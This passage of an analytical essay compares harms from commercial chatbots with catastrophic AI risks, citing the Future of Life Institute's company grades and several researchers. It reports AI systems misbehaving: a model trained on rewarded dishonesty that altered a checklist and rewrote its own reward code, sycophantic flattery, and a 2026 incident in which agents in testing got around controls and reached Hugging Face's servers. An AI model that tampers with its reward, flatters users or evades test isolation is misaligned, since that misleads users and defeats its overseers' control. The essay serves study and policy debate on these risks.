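| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company received a lower grade for current harms than for existential safety. But the grades for current harms depend heavily on how models perform in tests, so they don't show that companies handle their products well. Four of the nine indicators are sets of benchmarks. The others cover privacy, watermarks, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, military use, and major incidents. None of the nine is specifically about emotional dependence, advertising, or design for engagement.

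The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its measure probably understates current harm and that it should treat benchmark results as a floor. It added the indicator for major incidents in 2026, and reviewers used it to bring in evidence from real products. They cited the sexualized images made with Grok when criticizing xAI, and the Raine case when discussing OpenAI.

The institute still selects mainly developers of frontier models, so the index does not grade Character.AI or Replika. Reviewers did, however, count the lawsuits over Character.AI against Google DeepMind. A small company can therefore cause serious harm with another company's model without appearing in the index.

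Some reviewers saw limits to this approach. One called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and out of touch with real risks, including death. Another said alignment is arguably working "too well" in cases of psychosis and suicide, because the model goes along with what the user wants.

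## What the cases share and how they differ from catastrophic risk

In most of the product cases, companies could measure what earned them money much sooner than they could measure harm. A company sees a thumbs-up or an ad click within minutes, but a damaged friendship may take months to show and never appears in the company's data. Grok's images immediately and visibly harmed the women pictured, but X's engagement figures did not measure their distress. Advertising in ChatGPT only partly fits the pattern, since nobody has shown that it harms users.

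Catastrophic risks are worrying because one attack or one escaped model could do so much damage that nobody gets a chance to learn from it. Commercialization and catastrophic risks therefore need some different safeguards, but every difference between them has exceptions, and competition can weaken protection against both.

### Six points of comparison

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists three kinds of AI catastrophe: misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power among a few people. The table compares the product cases with misuse and loss of control. Concentration of power is harder to classify because it can have commercial causes, such as extreme inequality of wealth.

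| | Product cases | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A company's decision about design, price or release | Someone who wants to do harm and has a capable model's help | A model that acts against its developer's or user's intent |
| People harmed | Mostly users | Mostly people who never used the product | Possibly everyone |
| Spread | Many separate injuries | One attack, or a few | One failure that may grow quickly |
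| First visible | After release, in data on many users | Before release, as an ability in tests | Before release, as a tendency in tests |
| Reversible | Often, once the company changes the product | Rarely | Perhaps never |
| Cost of a fix to the company | Lost use or sales, because people like the harmful feature | Little for a narrow filter, much for a delayed release | Much for a delayed release, though better control can also help sales |

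The two kinds of risk differ least in source when the harm comes from misuse. Grok's users asked for the images and xAI made them easy to produce, so both contributed to the harm. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a similar example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal a password. Whether the email does harm depends on how the sender uses it, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

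Products also harm people other than their users. When a flattering chatbot persuades someone not to apologize, the other person in the quarrel is harmed too. The women in Grok's pictures had no more choice about being harmed than the victims of a cyberattack.

Misuse can also cause harm through many small incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, cites a database of AI incidents and hazards in the news. The number of records, which include many separate frauds and impersonations, rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, though greater press interest may explain some of the rise. A product fault can also spread suddenly, as when one faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. If many products run on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to exploit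 it in all of them.

Companies can find some product harms before a wide release if they look for them. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them answers. Those students did better in practice, but once the tutor was removed, they scored about 17 percent lower in exams than students who had never used AI. The company with the hypothetical study assistant could have run the same trial before launch, provided it measured exam results rather than return rates. By contrast, tests for dangerous abilities show what a model can do but not whether anyone will use it to do harm.

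Although reversibility clearly separates human extinction from a bad update, many cases fall in between. OpenAI could withdraw an update in a day, but no company can undo a suicide or recall a picture that strangers have saved. Many cyberattacks, however, cause damage that victims can repair.

The cost of a safeguard depends more on its type than on the type of risk it addresses. Suppose a chatbot earns $1 billion a year. A filter for weapons requests would cost the company $500,000 a year if it also drove away 0.05 percent of ordinary business. Removing praise would cost $60 million a year if it cut revenue by 6 percent. Delaying a new model by three months would cost $250 million if the model would have added another $1 billion a year, whether the company used the time to reduce flattery or to secure the model against misuse.

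### The case for separate treatment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people still in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced model causes mass harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 was speculative in this sense, because astronomers put it at 2 percent in early 2025 and further measurements then resolved the doubt. The risk of a nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative, because more observation would probably not settle it.

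Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is that organizations try out new systems on minor tasks before they trust them with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory. If they are right, society should worry far more about people and organizations using AI for their own ends, which can lead to harms such as job losses, inequality and a loss of trust.

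They also argue that protecting against one set of risks can make the other worse. Governments could try to contain dangerous models by limiting who may build them, but users would then depend on fewer and more powerful companies. Wider access to open models would reduce that dependence but make a dangerous model harder to contain. This is a good reason not to address all AI risks with one policy.

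Strauss and O'Reilly build on this view, arguing that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that investors and the public need to know about. Disclosure rules would have limited use if they covered only listed companies, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have raised huge sums privately. Strauss and O'Reilly would therefore require companies that raise money from the public on a large scale to meet public reporting standards, even if their shares are not listed.

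Their argument gives a reason to pay attention to commercial risks, but it does not show that catastrophic risks are small. A company can face strong market pressure and also build a model that it cannot control. The case for AI as a normal technology also does not count against regulating chatbots. As noted in a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, that case does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

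People who prioritize irreversible harms also want the two kinds of risk treated separately, but for the opposite reason. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving some risks less attention because they are labeled speculative. The group expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and to become so capable that predictions based on earlier technologies will be wrong.

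The AI Futures Project also doubts that cautious organizations will set the pace. It cites the commercial product Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 because of an untested update. After a brief shutdown, millions of people went on using it. The incident weakens the assumption that a system must behave well in minor tasks before people rely on it, though it does not show that Grok could have caused a catastrophe.

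Part of this dispute is about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a product contributes to 1,000 deaths a year, while a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected toll from the disaster is 10,000 deaths a year, ten times that of the product. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 100, and the product is the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate such a chance reliably, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by more than the factor of 100 between these two chances.

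Special safeguards against irreversible harm can make sense even when its exact probability is unknown. A company that releases an annoying chatbot can learn from complaints, but a large enough disaster may leave no chance to try again. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends that when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, systems be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment and people have ways to take over or shut them down. It recommends long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly, and a rapid response to harms that are frequent and fast-spreading but more local.

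This scheme sorts harms by urgency and consequences, not by whether they come from products or frontier models. Companion chatbots would probably need long-term monitoring, while Grok's images needed a rapid response. But the categories should not be too rigid, because in Grok's case a filter before release would have protected people better than any response afterward.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since set out when strong government action needs special justification, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A law against chatbots that pressure users to stay would score low on all three, while a ban on releasing a model because terrorists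 might misuse it would score high on at least the first two.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, than restrict models. For biological weapons, this includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They concede that attackers do not have to wait for AI to spread slowly through institutions. They also admit that the US government has been slow to invest in resilience. Until it does, resilience is a weak argument against restricting models.

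### Sycophancy and the exploitation of rewards

The best technical argument for treating the two kinds of risk as one problem is that both can arise from badly specified rewards. In training, a model may learn to earn a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that arguments for catastrophic risk often rely on examples of this. In one, an AI agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same targets because they earned points, and never finished the race. A chatbot can learn flattery in a similar way, praising a bad business plan because praise earns a thumbs-up.

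Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, made the connection in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She compared developers to a child who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't judge the candidates' work, so they may hire a "saint" who wants to help, a "sycophant" who does whatever pleases the child in the short term, or a "schemer" with a private agenda. A sycophant could ruin the company without meaning any harm, for instance by hiding bad news to avoid upsetting the child.

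*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that learns minor cheating will go on to do something worse. The researchers trained a model in a series of settings that rewarded dishonesty. It began by echoing users' political views and later learned to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to the code that set its reward, which it had not had during training. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

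This is evidence that one kind of reward exploitation can spread to another. But the tampering rate was about 0.14 percent, in settings the researchers had designed to be easy to exploit. The model had also practiced several kinds of cheating, so the result does not show that flattery alone leads to tampering. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that agents trained to maximize a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, as the boat was.

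A developer may also have to choose between pleasing its users and keeping its model honest. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) attributes some sycophancy to the methods that make models helpful, because those methods reward user satisfaction. More of this training could therefore make sycophancy worse. To fix this, a company would need a better measure of users' interests, which alignment researchers also need for more powerful models.

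The argument does not cover all the product cases, however. Grok did what its users asked, and an auction that picks the ad shown below an answer does not require the model to misbehave. Flattery can also occur without a technical failure. If managers knew that a chatbot flattered people and kept the flattery because users came back more often, the model would be doing what the company wanted. Better methods for making models follow their developers' intentions would not help those users.

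### Competition as a common cause

Competition is a factor in more of the cases than reward exploitation is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe races in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation in which companies cut corners on safety, because other people bore much of the cost and customers could not easily judge how safe the companies were. The races ended when regulation made companies bear more of that cost.

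But competition does not always reward the least careful company. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in self-driving cars, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. People can usually trace a crash to the car, so an unsafe company soon suffers the consequences. Chatbots are closer to social media, because it is hard to tell whether a lonely user would have been lonely without the chatbot.

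The change to Anthropic's pledge to pause is direct evidence that competition can also affect safeguards against catastrophe. The company had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

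The change does not show that Anthropic put profit above safety, because a company that fears catastrophe might also refuse to fall behind less careful developers. Suppose two companies are building dangerous models, and the chance of disaster is 4 percent if both continue, 3.5 percent if one pauses and 1 percent if both pause. A company that pauses alone may lose most of its customers while reducing the risk by only half a percentage point. If both pause, the risk falls by three percentage points and neither gains an advantage.

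A company can protect its own users from flattery without anyone else's agreement. If it has 100 million users and loses 6 million of them to a more flattering competitor, it still protects the other 94 million. Competition may discourage a company both from making its chatbot less flattering and from pausing development, but the claim that acting alone achieves little is a much better excuse for not pausing than for keeping the chatbot flattering.

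Critics can reply that a pledge to pause gives the public little protection if it lapses when competitors are close, because that is when companies are most likely to rush. Still, Anthropic weakened a promise and did not release a dangerous model, so the case shows pressure on a safeguard, not harm resulting from it. Companies also sometimes hold back despite competition, as OpenAI did when it paused some work on Astra.

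### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

Another argument is that product harms could themselves grow into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A "decisive" risk is one where a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. An "accumulative" risk is one where many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

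Her main example is set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, household devices have become tools for attacks on power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a distrusted government will struggle to calm a financial panic or organize a response to an attack. The scenario shows how such a collapse might happen but includes no estimate of how likely it is.

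*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), as summarized by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, describes a related process in which people gradually lose collective influence, without a sudden collapse, as AI takes over roles in the economy, culture and government. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* gives the familiar example of recommendation algorithms, which influence what people see and so affect culture and politics, and eventually the rules that governments make for AI.

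Companion chatbots and flattery could contribute to such a process. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that private conversations with agreeable chatbots will harden people's existing beliefs. They also point out that individually harmless outputs can cause harm in large numbers. Suppose a government agency can read 10,000 public comments a month, and AI tools raise the number it receives from 9,000 to 12,000. The backlog would grow by 2,000 a month and reach 24,000 after a year, even if every comment were honest and well written.

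Harms build up only if they arrive faster than people can repair them, and in this example the agency could hire more readers or use AI to sort the comments. Many small losses can also add up to a large total without making a collapse more likely. A study assistant that cost students $5 billion a year would cost them $50 billion over a decade, but that alone would not bring down a government. To support the accumulative argument, researchers would have to show that damage in one part of society makes failures elsewhere more likely. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds.

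Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual damage but think the damage is unlikely to be existential. They also note that her scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. Without the attackers, it is less clear how flattering chatbots and targeted ads would lead to collapse. The accumulative view gives governments a reason to monitor product harms for wider effects, but those harms can justify action on their own.

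### Whether AI safety covers every harm from AI

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field of AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many people in the field would probably accept this definition, but they often use "AI safety" to refer only to work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider which definition would be most useful as well as how people use the term now.

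Their concern is practical, because the boundaries of a field affect whom researchers work with, who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Under their definition, specialists in companion chatbots and specialists in biological weapons would both count as safety experts. Funders and governments would then judge each project on its merits rather than on whether it concerned a catastrophe.

Calling both kinds of work "safety research" would not make them the same, though. Medicine covers both heart disease and epidemics, but doctors treat and plan for them differently. A very broad definition of safety could also help companies avoid difficult commitments. If a developer promised to spend a fifth of its research budget on "safety", it could meet the target by improving filters for rude language and doing nothing about weapons risks, or by spending the whole amount on weapons risks and ignoring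 users' dependence on its chatbot. Separate spending targets for each kind of work would prevent both outcomes.

### The Hugging Face breach as a check

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's testing of its agents, not in a consumer product. According to the World Internet Conference, a model got around controls and affected real infrastructure. No user had asked for the attack, and no one had tuned the agents to sell ads or prolong conversations.

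On most of the six points, the breach is closer to loss of control than to the product cases. The agents acted outside the limits of the test, and the direct victim was another company. OpenAI's ordinary product measures, such as a crisis line or an audit of sycophancy, would not have caught or prevented it. The breach is therefore a reason for separate technical safeguards, such as better isolation of test systems.

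The OpenAI incident also shows a weakness in the usual approach to frontier risk. Developers test models before release to find dangers before anyone gets hurt, but here the test exposed an outside company to harm. The World Internet Conference also cites three incidents at Anthropic in which badly configured test environments let models reach and affect outside systems. Safeguards that begin only when a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent such incidents.

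The breach was not a catastrophe, and it does not show that a model could permanently escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that, much as they would expect, developers discovered dangerous behavior early and responded to it. But their argument relies on systems failing where mistakes do little damage, and this system reached a real company's servers. The incident also counts against the view that risk comes only from markets and not from rogue models.

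California claims that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety but has not proved it, so whether the breach had a commercial cause is still in dispute. Records showing that managers rejected stronger isolation to save time would support the claim. Even if the state proves a commercial cause, OpenAI would need different safeguards for its test systems than for a chatbot that flatters its users.
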